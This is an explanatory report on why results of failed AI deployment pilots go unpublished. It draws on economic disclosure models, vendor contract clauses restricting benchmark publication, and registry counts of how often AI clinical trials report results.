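# The File Drawer Problem for Failed AI Deployment Pilots

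## What the file drawer problem is and what counts as a failed AI pilot

The file drawer problem is the tendency of studies with null or unwelcome results to stay unpublished, which makes the published record more favourable than the full set of results. The name comes from psychology, and most research on the problem concerns psychology and medicine. It can also arise when organisations try out artificial intelligence. For example, a hospital, bank or ministry (the deployer) gets an AI tool from a supplier (the provider) or builds one itself, has some of its staff use it for a few months, and drops it when it disappoints. Another organisation considering the same tool a year later often has no report to read and may repeat the trial.

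In one documented case, reported by Toth (2025) in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, shelved at least six AI prototypes. They included Aigent, which summarised evidence for decisions on disability payments, and A-cubed, which was meant to give jobcentre staff quick access to advice. Two months earlier, the department had presented both tools as examples of how AI could support its staff, and its annual report had described them as successful. According to Tech Monitor, freedom of information requests by The Guardian revealed that the prototypes had been shelved, as well as problems with scalability, reliability and testing.

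The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), found no systematic mechanism for gathering and spreading what departments learned from pilots. Yet 70% of the 87 government bodies in an earlier official survey were piloting or planning AI. In February 2026, the Treasury set up a panel of outside experts whose tasks included testing whether departments share lessons from pilots effectively (Dunton, 2026, *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*).

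### Rosenthal's file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. So if a hundred teams each test a treatment that does nothing, about five will get a significant result by luck, an error statisticians call Type I. In Rosenthal's extreme case, journals publish only those 5% and the other 95% stay in file drawers at the lab. Readers would then find only positive studies of a useless treatment, even though no researcher faked anything.

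Rosenthal presented this as the worst case and did not claim that psychology had reached it. Nobody could know how many studies had gone unpublished, but researchers could calculate how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

Journals filter out some studies, and researchers hold back others themselves. In earlier work cited by Cooper, DeNeve and Charlton, Anthony Greenwald asked authors whether they would submit a study for publication after the first full test of their main hypothesis. If the result was significant, 41% said they would, compared with 5% if it was not.

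AI pilots fit Rosenthal's description only loosely. Many have no significance threshold, and "success" may mean that a manager liked the tool's output, so nothing limits chance successes to 5%. An organisation can also truthfully announce an early success and then not report the later failure, as happened with Aigent and A-cubed.

### Bias, selective reporting and plain silence

Results can go missing with or without bias. In *Publication and related biases in health services research*, Ayorinde, Williams and colleagues (2020) define publication bias as occurring when the direction or strength of a finding influences whether, or how soon, it is published. Selective reporting happens within a published study, when the team leaves out or changes some of the outcomes it had planned to report. Plain non-publication is unrelated to the result. For example, the project lead may have changed jobs,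 or nobody may have found the time to publish.

Unpublished results distort the apparent success rate when organisations are less likely to publish failures than successes. Suppose 100 pilots take place, of which 40 succeed and 60 fail. If organisations publish one in five whatever the outcome, outsiders see about 8 successes and 12 failures, and the success rate is still about 40%. If organisations publish half of their successes but only a tenth of their failures, outsiders see 20 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 77%. Unpublished results matter for safety even when the success rate is accurate. If just one of the 100 pilots uncovered a dangerous fault, a one-in-five chance of publication would mean an 80% chance that nobody outside hears of it.

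It is hard to tell from outside whether a missing result reflects publication bias or plain non-publication. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, reviewed 54 surveys of researchers who had left studies unpublished. In the median survey, 85% of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal. Lack of time or low priority accounted for 33%, an unimportant or negative result for 12%, and rejection by a journal for 6%. At face value, most of this is plain non-publication. But Song and colleagues point out that a researcher with time for one paper will tend to write up the exciting result, so some of the 33% is probably publication bias.

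About a third of the health researchers surveyed for *Extent, Awareness and Perception of Dissemination Bias in Qualitative Research* said that important findings were missing from at least one of their published reports. AI pilots also leave plenty of room for selective reporting. An advocacy essay by the research group tairc, *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, gives the example of a pilot that passes for a success because users completed their work, although the people reviewing the output had handled the model's errors without drawing attention to them.

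### Proof of concept, pilot and production

A proof of concept tests whether an AI system can do a task at all, usually outside live work. A bank might run a fraud detector over last year's transactions. A pilot is a limited trial in live work, run to decide whether to deploy the system fully. In the bank's pilot, the detector would flag live payments at only one branch. Production is regular, full use after the pilot stage.

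*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells US agencies to list each use of AI as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. It defines a pilot as a use "deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity", which is close to circular. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence* is clearer about what a pilot is for. The Treasury tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, to learn how far it could be used, whether the department could introduce it safely, and what benefits and difficulties it would bring. The Treasury published the evaluation, so not every pilot goes unreported.

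People use the terms "prototype", "pilot" and "proof of concept" loosely, and Tech Monitor's account of the British welfare tools uses all three. The label can affect what outsiders learn. A government spokesperson told Toth that proofs of concept are deliberately short and that not all of them are expected to last. That is reasonable, since there is little point in a test that cannot fail, but it also lets an organisation present almost any ending as planned. In *Issues relating to AI Document Understanding and Client Advisor Knowledge Assist systems*, a reply to a freedom of information request, Social Security Scotland left two questions unanswered as "not applicable", saying that the system was a proof of concept that never went live.

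### Four kinds of failure

People call a pilot "failed" for at least four different reasons, and these differ in how much they reveal about safety.

The system may perform badly, as when a fraud detector flags honest customers or a triage tool misses urgent cases. Such errors are safety information wherever a mistake could hurt someone, even if the pilot ended before anyone was harmed.

The system may perform well and still bring no benefit. A transcription tool might be accurate, but it saves no time if doctors spend as long checking its notes as they once spent writing their own. That is mostly a finding about value for money, but it becomes a finding about safety when the system was expected to improve safety, such as by catching more infections.

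The system may cause harm or nearly cause it. Such incidents clearly matter for safety, and they also give the organization legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet.

Lastly, the organisation may drop the system because of cost, politics or lack of use. The stated reason may be incomplete, even if it seems to reveal little about safety. For example, staff may have stopped using a tool because they had caught it making things up. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) describes the shutdown of Alpaca, a Stanford language model that critics had faulted for spreading misinformation. The university's spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of maintaining it.

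Chappidi and Singh also compared the public reasons for abandoning AI systems with those practitioners give anonymously. They took 91 cases of abandoned systems from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and gathered 17 more cases through a survey. In five of those 17, the organisation had carried on with a system the respondent thought it should have abandoned.

| Reason contributing to abandonment | Public cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
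|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |

Seventeen cases from volunteers cannot establish a rate, and a repository of controversies will naturally contain many ethical ones. Still, anyone who knew only the public cases would conclude that organisations rarely drop AI because they lack money, data or skills. Only 5% of the systems in the public cases were at the pilot stage when they were dropped, while 85% had already been deployed.

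A pilot that stops an organisation from deploying a bad system has served its purpose, and its result is useful to any other organisation considering the same system.

### Negative results, near misses and incidents

A negative result is a finding that a system did not do what the organisation tried it for, or that it did harm. A null result is a negative result in which the trial found no detectable effect. An inconclusive trial, by contrast, was too small or too messy to settle the question. tairc's essay also distinguishes invalid results, in which the test was broken and supports no conclusion about the system.

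A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or by chance. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm.

Suppose a hospital pilots a tool that drafts medication lists for patients going home. After three months, the evaluation team finds that the tool's lists contain more errors than the doctors' own, which is a negative result. One list left out a patient's penicillin allergy, but the pharmacist noticed before handing over the drug, so this was a near miss. On another ward, nobody noticed the same omission and the patient had a severe reaction, which makes it an incident. The software fault was the same in both cases, and whether it became an incident depended on who was checking. A count of incidents alone would therefore leave out most of what the hospital learned about the tool.

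Organisations that collect such events classify them differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, reserves "incident" for actual harm and places near misses among "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide* includes both alleged harm and near harm under "incident", so the two sources' counts are not comparable. But the OECD definition counts financial and reputational harm to organisations as harm to property, and it includes harm that arises while a system is still in development. Under a literal reading, a pilot that only lost a bank a lot of money could qualify as an AI incident, though few banks would think to report it.

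### Where results vanish

A result can drop out of sight at any of four points between the trial and the next organisation that needs it.

1. Nobody measures it. If the organisation did not record how the work went before the tool arrived, it has nothing to compare the pilot with. Chappidi and Singh cite an Italian algorithm for moving teachers between schools. Its builders lacked the technical expertise for the job, an evaluation proved impossible, and the system was eventually abandoned.

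2. Somebody measures it but nobody writes it up. The numbers stay in a meeting, a slide deck or a dashboard that disappears with the project team. Most of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to go on with a system, and without a process there may be no document either.

3. The team writes a report and the organisation keeps it. Ayorinde and colleagues describe a survey of academics who had evaluated health information systems. About half of the evaluations appeared in journals, proceedings or books, some of the rest went into internal reports or local publications, and roughly a third were unpublished. The reasons included "political or legal reasons" and that the study was only for internal use. Fewer than one in five of the people approached gave usable answers, so the proportions are rough.

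4. The result is public and nobody can find it. *The mysterious case of the disappearing pilot study* followed up 484 conference abstracts on early trials of health behaviour programmes and counted 267 as unpublished. When the researchers wrote to the authors, 43 replied, and six of those could point to a matching paper that the search had missed. If specialists working through academic databases overlook published papers, a hospital manager has little hope of finding a reply to someone else's freedom of information request.

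Better search could help with the last of these. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures in the file drawer made sense when finding an old failure took more effort than repeating it, and that large language models have reversed this by making large amounts of failure data searchable. The argument applies only to results that someone has measured, written down and released.

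### How a company pilot differs from a study

Before a well-run clinical trial starts, the team writes a protocol that fixes what it will measure and enters the trial in a public register. The law requires registration for some kinds of trial. Afterwards, the team can send its results to journals. A company pilot usually has no protocol, registration, journal or duty to publish. Hospital improvement projects are similar. Ayorinde and colleagues note that hospitals start them to improve a service, not to produce general knowledge, so there are fewer checks against publishing only the newsworthy successes.

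Song and colleagues report that about half of medical and health studies go unpublished, even though researchers' careers depend on publishing. *Reproducibility* (2025) observes that negative results seldom appear in AI research either, because journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them. The careers of a bank's innovation team don't depend on publishing, so companies probably don't disclose more of their failures than researchers do.

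For company pilots, though, that remains an inference. The natural measure is the disclosure rate, the share of completed trials whose results became public within a stated time. Calculating it requires the total number of completed trials. A register of clinical trials provides that number for the trials it lists, but company pilots have no equivalent register, so an outsider who finds ten published failures cannot tell whether they came from twenty pilots or two thousand.

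## Why organisations disclose or hide poor results

Because no register lists company pilots, outsiders mostly learn what organisations choose to tell them. Economists have studied this kind of choice since around 1980, usually for sellers who know the quality of their goods or managers who know how their firm is doing. They first concluded that nearly everyone would disclose, even without a legal requirement. Since firms plainly don't, later theorists worked out which assumptions were wrong.

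### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. To apply it to AI, suppose many firms sell AI tools and each has piloted its own. Results run from 0 (useless) to 1 (flawless), and every value is equally likely. Buyers know each firm has a result, and they pay a price equal to the result they expect. A firm can publish its result or keep quiet, but it cannot lie.

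If results were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every firm kept quiet, buyers would assume each firm had the average result, 0.5. Firms with results above 0.5 would be underpaid, so they would publish. Buyers would then value the remaining silent firms, all between 0 and 0.5, at 0.25. Firms above 0.25 would publish too, and buyers would value the rest at 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a firm with the worst possible result had nothing to gain by publishing.

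Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that an outcome in which some firms stay silent is stable only if all the silent firms have the same result. Buyers value each silent firm at the average for all silent firms, so if those firms' results differ, at least one is above the average and would do better by publishing.

The argument holds only if outsiders know that a result exists and disclosure is free and credible. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that Grossman and Milgrom relied on fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. That condition is hard to meet for AI pilots, because a company that reports "30% faster" may have chosen the task, the comparison and the staff, and a buyer has no easy way to check.

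### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if publishing has a cost, such as an auditor's fee or information that helps a rival. Suppose the cost is 0.1 on the same scale, and firms with results below some threshold T keep quiet. Buyers then value a silent firm at T/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so T − 0.1 = T/2, which makes T 0.2 and hides the bottom fifth of results. A firm with a result of 0.15 would be left with 0.05 if it published, but gets 0.1 if it keeps quiet. If the cost reaches 0.5, no firm gains by publishing, however good its result.

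Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure costs every firm the same amount, a simplification that Smith says critics often attack. The real cost may depend on the result, and good results are sometimes expensive to reveal. If a bank finds that an AI tool halves its fraud losses, publishing the figure gives other banks a reason to buy the tool. In the models of competing firms that Smith surveys, firms tend to keep good news private when it is also good news for their rivals.

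### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would affect the firm's share price but not its earnings. He answered that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has any information, so they cannot tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that has no result.

A company that says nothing about AI may never have run a pilot, may have run one without measuring the results, or may have measured them and found that the pilot failed.

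Let p be the probability that a firm has a measured result, and let x be the threshold below which it keeps quiet. The silent firms are then a mixture:

- A share 1 − p of all firms have no result. Buyers expect 0.5 from them.
- A share px have a result below x. Their average is x/2.

Buyers value silence at the average for the whole mixture:

[(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

A firm whose result is exactly x must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so this average has to equal x. Multiplying out gives

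px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability that a firm has a result (p) | Firms keep quiet below (x) | Average published result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The true average is 0.5 in every row. At p = 0.5, about 50 of every 100 firms have no result, 21 hide a poor one and 29 publish. Buyers cannot tell which 21 of the 71 silent firms are hiding a poor result. At p = 0.9, only 10 firms have no result, so it is much harder for a firm hiding a poor result to pass as one of them, and 68 firms publish.

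In Dye's model, outsiders can't protect themselves by being pessimistic about AI pilots in general. Smith shows that, when results are normally distributed, changing the average doesn't change the probability of disclosure. If everyone expects pilots to go badly, a mediocre result becomes good news and the firm publishes it, while firms with worse results keep quiet.

### Making it known that a pilot took place

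A higher p does change the outcome. If outsiders learn from a public register, a procurement notice or the company's own press release that a pilot took place, silence afterwards looks worse, and more firms do better by publishing. As p approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and unravelling is again complete. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a later model by Dye in which the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Ebert and Schneider (2017) studied firms that are unsure what the market knows, and concluded that there is no simple answer to whether better-informed investors bring more disclosure.

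In the model, p is the probability of a measured result, and an organisation can lower it by measuring less during a pilot. If a register makes withholding results damaging, some organisations may decide not to collect them. Economists have modelled sellers who avoid learning about their own quality so that nobody can demand the data. A register of AI pilots would therefore work better if organisations had to state in advance what they would measure and when they would finish.

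Outsiders also have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* with 212 students at New York University, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal it or say nothing, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders could reveal the number at no cost but could not lie about it, and everyone knew that the sender had a number, so theory predicted full unravelling.

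Senders with a 1 revealed it 5.7% of the time, those with a 2 did so 40.8% of the time, and those with a 3 did so 88.6% of the time. Senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it in more than 97% of cases. The hidden numbers averaged 1.58, but receivers guessed 2.02 on average, so a sender with a 2 lost nothing by hiding it. A second study with 120 people at Harvard produced similar results.

Jin and colleagues then tried to make the receivers more sceptical. Telling them the average of the revealed numbers made no difference, but telling them how often senders had revealed each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more. In a separate experiment, players learned the true number after every round, and behaviour moved towards full unravelling. Buyers of AI seldom get such feedback. Giving them disclosure rates by outcome would be more practical, but only someone who knows the unpublished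 results, such as a regulator, could compile those rates.

### Reasons to keep quiet

If an AI tool causes injury or financial loss during a pilot, a candid public report could help the victim sue the organisation that deployed it. That organisation may be unable to recover much from the tool's provider. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the standard terms of 86 generative AI tools. A substantial majority ruled out negligence claims against the provider, disclaimed its warranties and capped damages. Large customers can negotiate other terms, which the study did not cover.

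**Investors.** Most disclosure models are about share prices, and they apply most directly to AI providers that are publicly traded or raising money. A provider whose value depends on expected growth has a lot to lose from a report that customers tried its product and stopped using it. A deployer such as a bank has less at stake, unless it has told shareholders to expect savings from AI.

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms racing for the same discovery. Both start on a risky line of research that may be a dead end, and either can switch to a safe line with a smaller reward. Successes are public, but neither firm can see what the other is working on or whether it has hit a dead end. A firm that discovers a dead end switches without telling anyone, and its rival keeps wasting money on it. Firms strictly prefer to hide the dead end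 if the safe line is worth anything at all, and have no advantage in hiding it only when the safe line is worth nothing.

A second, less obvious loss can occur when a firm sees no success from its rival, wrongly suspects a dead end, and gives up on research that would have worked. In Akcigit and Liu's model, only the less productive firm gives up too soon. They propose that a third party collect payments from both firms in advance and use the money to reward whichever firm reveals a dead end.

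The model fits two companies racing to build the same AI product. It fits organisations that only use AI less well, because one bank's fraud detector does not stop another bank from installing one. It explains little about two public hospitals in different cities, since neither gains when the other wastes its budget. If such hospitals still don't share their failures, competition is probably not the reason.

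The manager who decides whether to report a failed pilot may have proposed it, and reporting the failure could harm their career. Smith cites Berger and Hann (2007) on firms whose accounts withheld the performance of individual business segments, partly because managers' interests differed from those of the owners. A manager could similarly hide a failed pilot by reporting only on the AI programme as a whole.

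**Funders.** McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed researchers from 208 published trials of programmes to change health behaviour, such as smoking or diet. Of the 98 who answered the relevant questions, 18% reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress or alter findings. The most common complaint, from 9%, was that the funder was reluctant to publish results it considered unfavourable. Four respondents said a funder had tried to discredit members of the research team.

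Only half of the authors responded, so the true figure for these trials could be from 9% to 59%. The survey also missed any trial that a funder had blocked completely, because it started from published papers. No author with industry funding reported suppression, but the numbers were small. McCrabb and colleagues also cite a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists in which 34% of government respondents, 30% of industry respondents and 5% of university respondents reported suppression. The government figure also matters for AI because ministries both fund and run pilots.

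*Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) considers firms that do not know what their audience would like to hear. A hospital that reports a large saving in staff time might please its funders but alarm its nurses. An organisation may even withhold a good result because publishing it would make silence about the next pilot harder to explain. Jin and colleagues credit earlier work by Grubb with identifying this motive.

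### Contracts that restrict publication

A deployer that wants to publish its results may have already agreed not to. Some software licences have long included a "DeWitt clause", named after the computer scientist David DeWitt. *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) describes the clause as preventing users and competitors from publishing benchmark results. Several AI companies now have similar terms.

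The broadest example is in the *Master Services Agreement* (2026) of Cognition, which sells AI software for programmers. Customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Read literally, this would stop a bank from announcing that the tool had failed half of its assigned tasks, though the agreement does allow disclosures that the law requires. It also provides for a written case study if Cognition requests one and the customer consents, which gives them an approved way to publish successes. Customers can report defects to Cognition, but it has no duty to tell other customers about them.

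Other companies' terms vary:

- NVIDIA's terms for NIM, its software for running AI models, forbid customers to disclose benchmarking or performance data without written permission, apart from some listed exceptions. The clause appears on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in terms of service.
- SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover business use of the Grok models, treat non-public beta products as the company's confidential information. Pilots often involve early versions, so this could cover a good deal of what a customer learns.
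- Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) classify all of its services, and the contract terms themselves, as confidential. Information that is already public is exempt.
- Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat the test. In return, AWS may test the customer's products and publish the results, according to the clause on ConductAtlas.

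Four restrictive contracts do not show how common limits on publication are, and Newman and Sawicki's study covered copyright, disputes and changes to terms instead. It is also unclear whether providers would enforce such limits. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that users regularly violate AI companies' terms and that companies have done little in response beyond suspending some accounts. But it discusses restrictions on how people use models, such as bans on building a competing model or spreading disinformation.

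A contract clause can deter publication even if no court would uphold it. Newman and Sawicki cite research finding that legally void terms still discourage people from asserting their rights. A hospital's lawyer who reads Cognition's clause will probably advise against publishing, and the hospital gains little by taking the risk. tairc argues that organisations should separate what they legally cannot disclose from what they agreed to keep quiet for convenience. It adds that if a contract blocks findings that affect public risk, signing it may have been the mistake. A deployer has the most leverage before the pilot starts, when it can still ask for the right to publish.

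### Reasons to disclose

Smith cites a 2020 analysis by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that firms issued pessimistic forecasts more often than standard disclosure models could explain. One explanation is that the models assume managers care only about the current share price. A manager who expects to make many more announcements may accept a loss now in order to be believed later. An AI provider that publishes its failures could likewise make its success claims more credible, but only if buyers remember which providers were candid.

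Firms may also fear being sued for staying silent. Where the law requires disclosure, the penalty for hiding a result can exceed the damage from publishing it. But if the law covers only harmful results, people may take silence to mean that no harm occurred, which benefits any organisation that hides harm without being caught.

If journalists or a freedom of information request will probably expose a failure, the organisation may explain it first, or it may wait. Smith describes a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer in which a firm has a reason to delay its own announcement if it expects related news to become public soon. The Department for Work and Pensions had not volunteered the news of its shelved prototypes, which came to light through information requests.

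Recruitment is a more speculative motive for disclosure. Researchers who want to publish may prefer an employer that lets them report negative results. This preference would matter more to an AI laboratory than to an insurer's claims department.

Finally, a deployer may want to warn others about a bad product. A public warning benefits other organisations almost entirely, while the deployer bears the legal risk and admits to a poor purchase. Telling peers privately is often safer, but the warning then reaches only people the deployer happens to know and doesn't enter the public record.

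### Where providers and deployers disagree

In most disclosure models, one firm decides whether to reveal one result. An AI pilot usually involves at least two organisations, and their interests in disclosure depend on what went wrong.

| Outcome of the pilot | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works | Wants a public case study | May publish for prestige, or keep quiet to stay ahead of rivals |
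| The tool performs badly | Wants silence | Could blame the provider, but would have to admit to a poor choice |
| The tool works but staff misuse or ignore it | Might like to explain, but risks offending a customer | Wants silence |
| Someone is harmed | Wants silence, though its contract may limit its liability | Wants silence, and may be the easier one to sue |

The table suggests that the deployer and the provider are most likely to disagree about disclosure when the tool caused the failure. A ban on publishing performance information also protects the provider most in these cases. When the deployer is at fault or someone is harmed, both may prefer silence, in which case no contract clause is needed to keep the results private.

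A deployer may have run a single pilot that outsiders don't know about, which is the situation in Dye's model. A large provider, however, has watched many customers try its product and can't credibly claim not to know how many gave up. When a firm clearly has the information, Smith considers disclosure costs the better explanation for its silence. Announcing that pilots exist should therefore put pressure on deployers but much less on providers, who might publish their customers' abandonment rates only if buyers insisted on them or competitors published theirs first.

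### What the theory predicts

These arguments lead to several predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. **Organisations disclose good results more often than bad ones.** A fair test has to identify the pilots before anyone knows how they ended, and then count how many of each kind became public. The gap should be smaller where a success would help competitors.

2. **Disclosure is more common where trials are registered.** Registration tells outsiders that a result should exist. A simple comparison would not settle the matter, because organisations that register voluntarily may be more open to begin with. Better evidence would come from a rule that made a whole group of organisations register at once.

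3. **Organisations rarely report their own failures voluntarily.** Most known failures should come from journalists, courts, auditors, outside researchers or legal requirements. A database of AI failures that relies on voluntary reports should receive few from the organisations responsible.

4. **The failures that organisations do volunteer are mild.** In both Verrecchia's and Dye's models, firms publish somewhat disappointing results and hide the worst. Voluntary accounts should therefore describe tools that saved less time than hoped more often than tools that endangered someone. If organisations volunteered their most serious failures as readily as their minor ones, reputation or conscience would have to matter more than these models allow.

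## Registered clinical trials of AI and how many report results

To test the first of these predictions, researchers need a list of trials made before the results were known. Medicine's public registers are such lists, and follow-ups of AI trials rely mostly on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. An entry there stays public whatever the trial finds, so anyone can later count how many finished trials have not reported results.

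### Following every study to its end

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 experiments from a US programme that runs survey experiments for academics. The programme keeps a list of every experiment it has accepted, and all of them had passed the same peer review. The results were sorted into strong, mixed and null. About 60% of the strong results had been published, compared with about 20% of the null ones.

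Most of that gap arose before any journal was involved. Researchers never wrote up about 65% of the null results, compared with about 5% of the strong ones. Of the null results they did write up, more than half were published, which is close to the share for strong results.

Franco and colleagues also asked the researchers why they had not written up their null results, and 26 gave detailed answers. Fifteen had given up because they believed a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. Two later published support for their original hypothesis using smaller samples. The nine who moved on are consistent with Song and colleagues' suspicion that researchers who cite "lack of time" often just didn't get an exciting result.

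A follow-up like this normally shows that a result is missing but not what it was. Franco and colleagues could find the missing results through the programme's archive and the researchers. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States submit their trial results to the FDA whether or not they publish them, so Turner and colleagues could compare the agency's reviews with the journal articles.

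The FDA judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 3 were published as negative. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%. In a 2022 update on four newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues found some improvement. Journals published all 15 positive trials, and 7 of the 15 negative ones were accurately reported as negative.

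### What happened to 316 AI studies

Maru (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, applied the method to AI. Maru's team searched ClinicalTrials.gov for studies that mentioned AI or machine learning and had both started and finished between 2010 and 2023. They found 842. The registry classes 357 of these as interventional, meaning that researchers assigned people to an intervention, and this report counts those as trials. The other 485 were observational. The team then looked for results in the registry's results section and in journal articles indexed by the PubMed or Scopus databases.

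Only 316 of the studies had finished before 2021 and so had three full years to report. Their disclosure rates within those three years were as follows.

| Studies completed before 2021 | Number | Results on the registry | Journal article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 316 | 7.0% | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Trials | 136 | 11.0% | 25.0% | 30.1% |
| Randomised trials | 74 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 36.5% |

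A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the AI tool or the usual care, which makes it the most reliable of these designs. Nearly two thirds of the randomised trials had disclosed nothing after three years. The observational studies disclosed much less often, at 24 of 180 (13%), a figure calculated by subtraction.

The paper's main finding was originally that 82.3% of all 842 studies had not disclosed results three years after completion. But many of them had finished less than three years before the search, so their teams still had time to report. Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, based the main finding on the 316 older studies instead, of which 79.4% had not disclosed results. The conclusion barely changed, but work that cites the first version may still use the 82.3% figure.

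The share of studies with results published in a journal rose from 9% for those that finished in 2018 to 17% for 2019 and 22% for 2020.

### Sponsors and regulation

Maru broke the results down by sponsor and regulation only for the full set of 842, so these rates are too low and are useful mainly for comparing groups.

| Group | Studies | Results on the registry | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
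| Hospitals | 340 | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Universities | 259 | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Industry | 146 | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| Non-profit organisations | 44 | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Government | 18 | 11% | 16.7% |
| FDA-regulated | 59 | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Not FDA-regulated | 783 | 4.1% | 13.2% |

Companies published about as often as hospitals and universities did, which suggests that commercial secrecy is not the main reason results go unpublished. However, companies can choose which studies to register, and may not register the ones they most want to keep private.

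The gap between FDA-regulated studies and others is much larger. FDA-regulated studies were almost six times as likely to post results on the registry, and US law requires some of them to do so. Teams posted results for 14% of studies in North America and 1% of those in Europe, while journal publication rates were nearly equal, at 16% and 14%. These differences suggest that legal duties affect posting more than a general culture of openness does. But only 59 studies were FDA-regulated, and they may have differed in other ways, such as having more money or a product close to sale.

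### How many articles the search missed

Maru's team searched for articles by trial registration number, so the search could miss an article that left the number out. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials, mostly unrelated to AI, and found the number in only 37% of abstracts and 45% of full manuscripts. Maru's search was less likely to miss articles than those figures suggest, because it also covered a separate PubMed field for registration numbers and the articles listed in each registry entry. However, an article counted only if it also mentioned AI in its title, abstract or keywords, so a trial that used machine learning as a minor part of its analysis could publish its main results and still appear unpublished.

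The possible error is large. The search found articles for 34 of the 136 older trials, but nobody knows what share of the existing articles it missed. If it missed half, for example, 68 trials would have articles, and at least 50% of the trials would have disclosed their results instead of 30%.

The main count also excluded preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Computer scientists use them heavily, so excluding them could have been a serious omission. Maru's team checked six preprint servers and found only eight studies that had a preprint and no other disclosure. Including them raised the rate for all 842 studies from 17.7% to 18.6%. That check also relied on registration numbers, which computer scientists may be even less likely than doctors to include.

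These limits make it hard to say whether AI is worse than the rest of medicine. Maru compared the 30.1% for AI trials with earlier counts for other kinds:

- 60.7% of cancer trials disclosed results within two years.
- 46.3% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health did so within 30 months.
- 35.9% of trials at US academic medical centres did so within two years.
- 31% of trials approved by the ethics committee of a Spanish hospital did so within three years.

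Maru describes the AI rate as notably lower than all of these, which overstates the difference from the Spanish hospital's rate. Maru also acknowledges that many of the non-AI trials may have been required by law or by their funders to report results.

The share of trials found to have results also depends on how thorough the search is. *Current State of Clinical Trials for Keloid Management*, on treatments for raised scars, also searched PubMed by registration number and found results for 13 of 52 completed trials, or 25%. The California study counted posters and conference abstracts too, waited five years, and found results in some form for 81% of its trials. AI trials may well report results less often than comparable drug trials, but different search methods could explain much of the gap.

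### A second count with higher rates

For *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (2025), He, Yang and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov and the EU's register for studies in which AI was part of the intervention. They found 3,710, of which 1,106 were complete. Teams had posted results on a registry for 101 of the completed studies (9.1%) and published articles on 380 (34.4%). Because 26 studies had both, 455 (41%) had results in a registry, an article or both, twice the rate Maru found.

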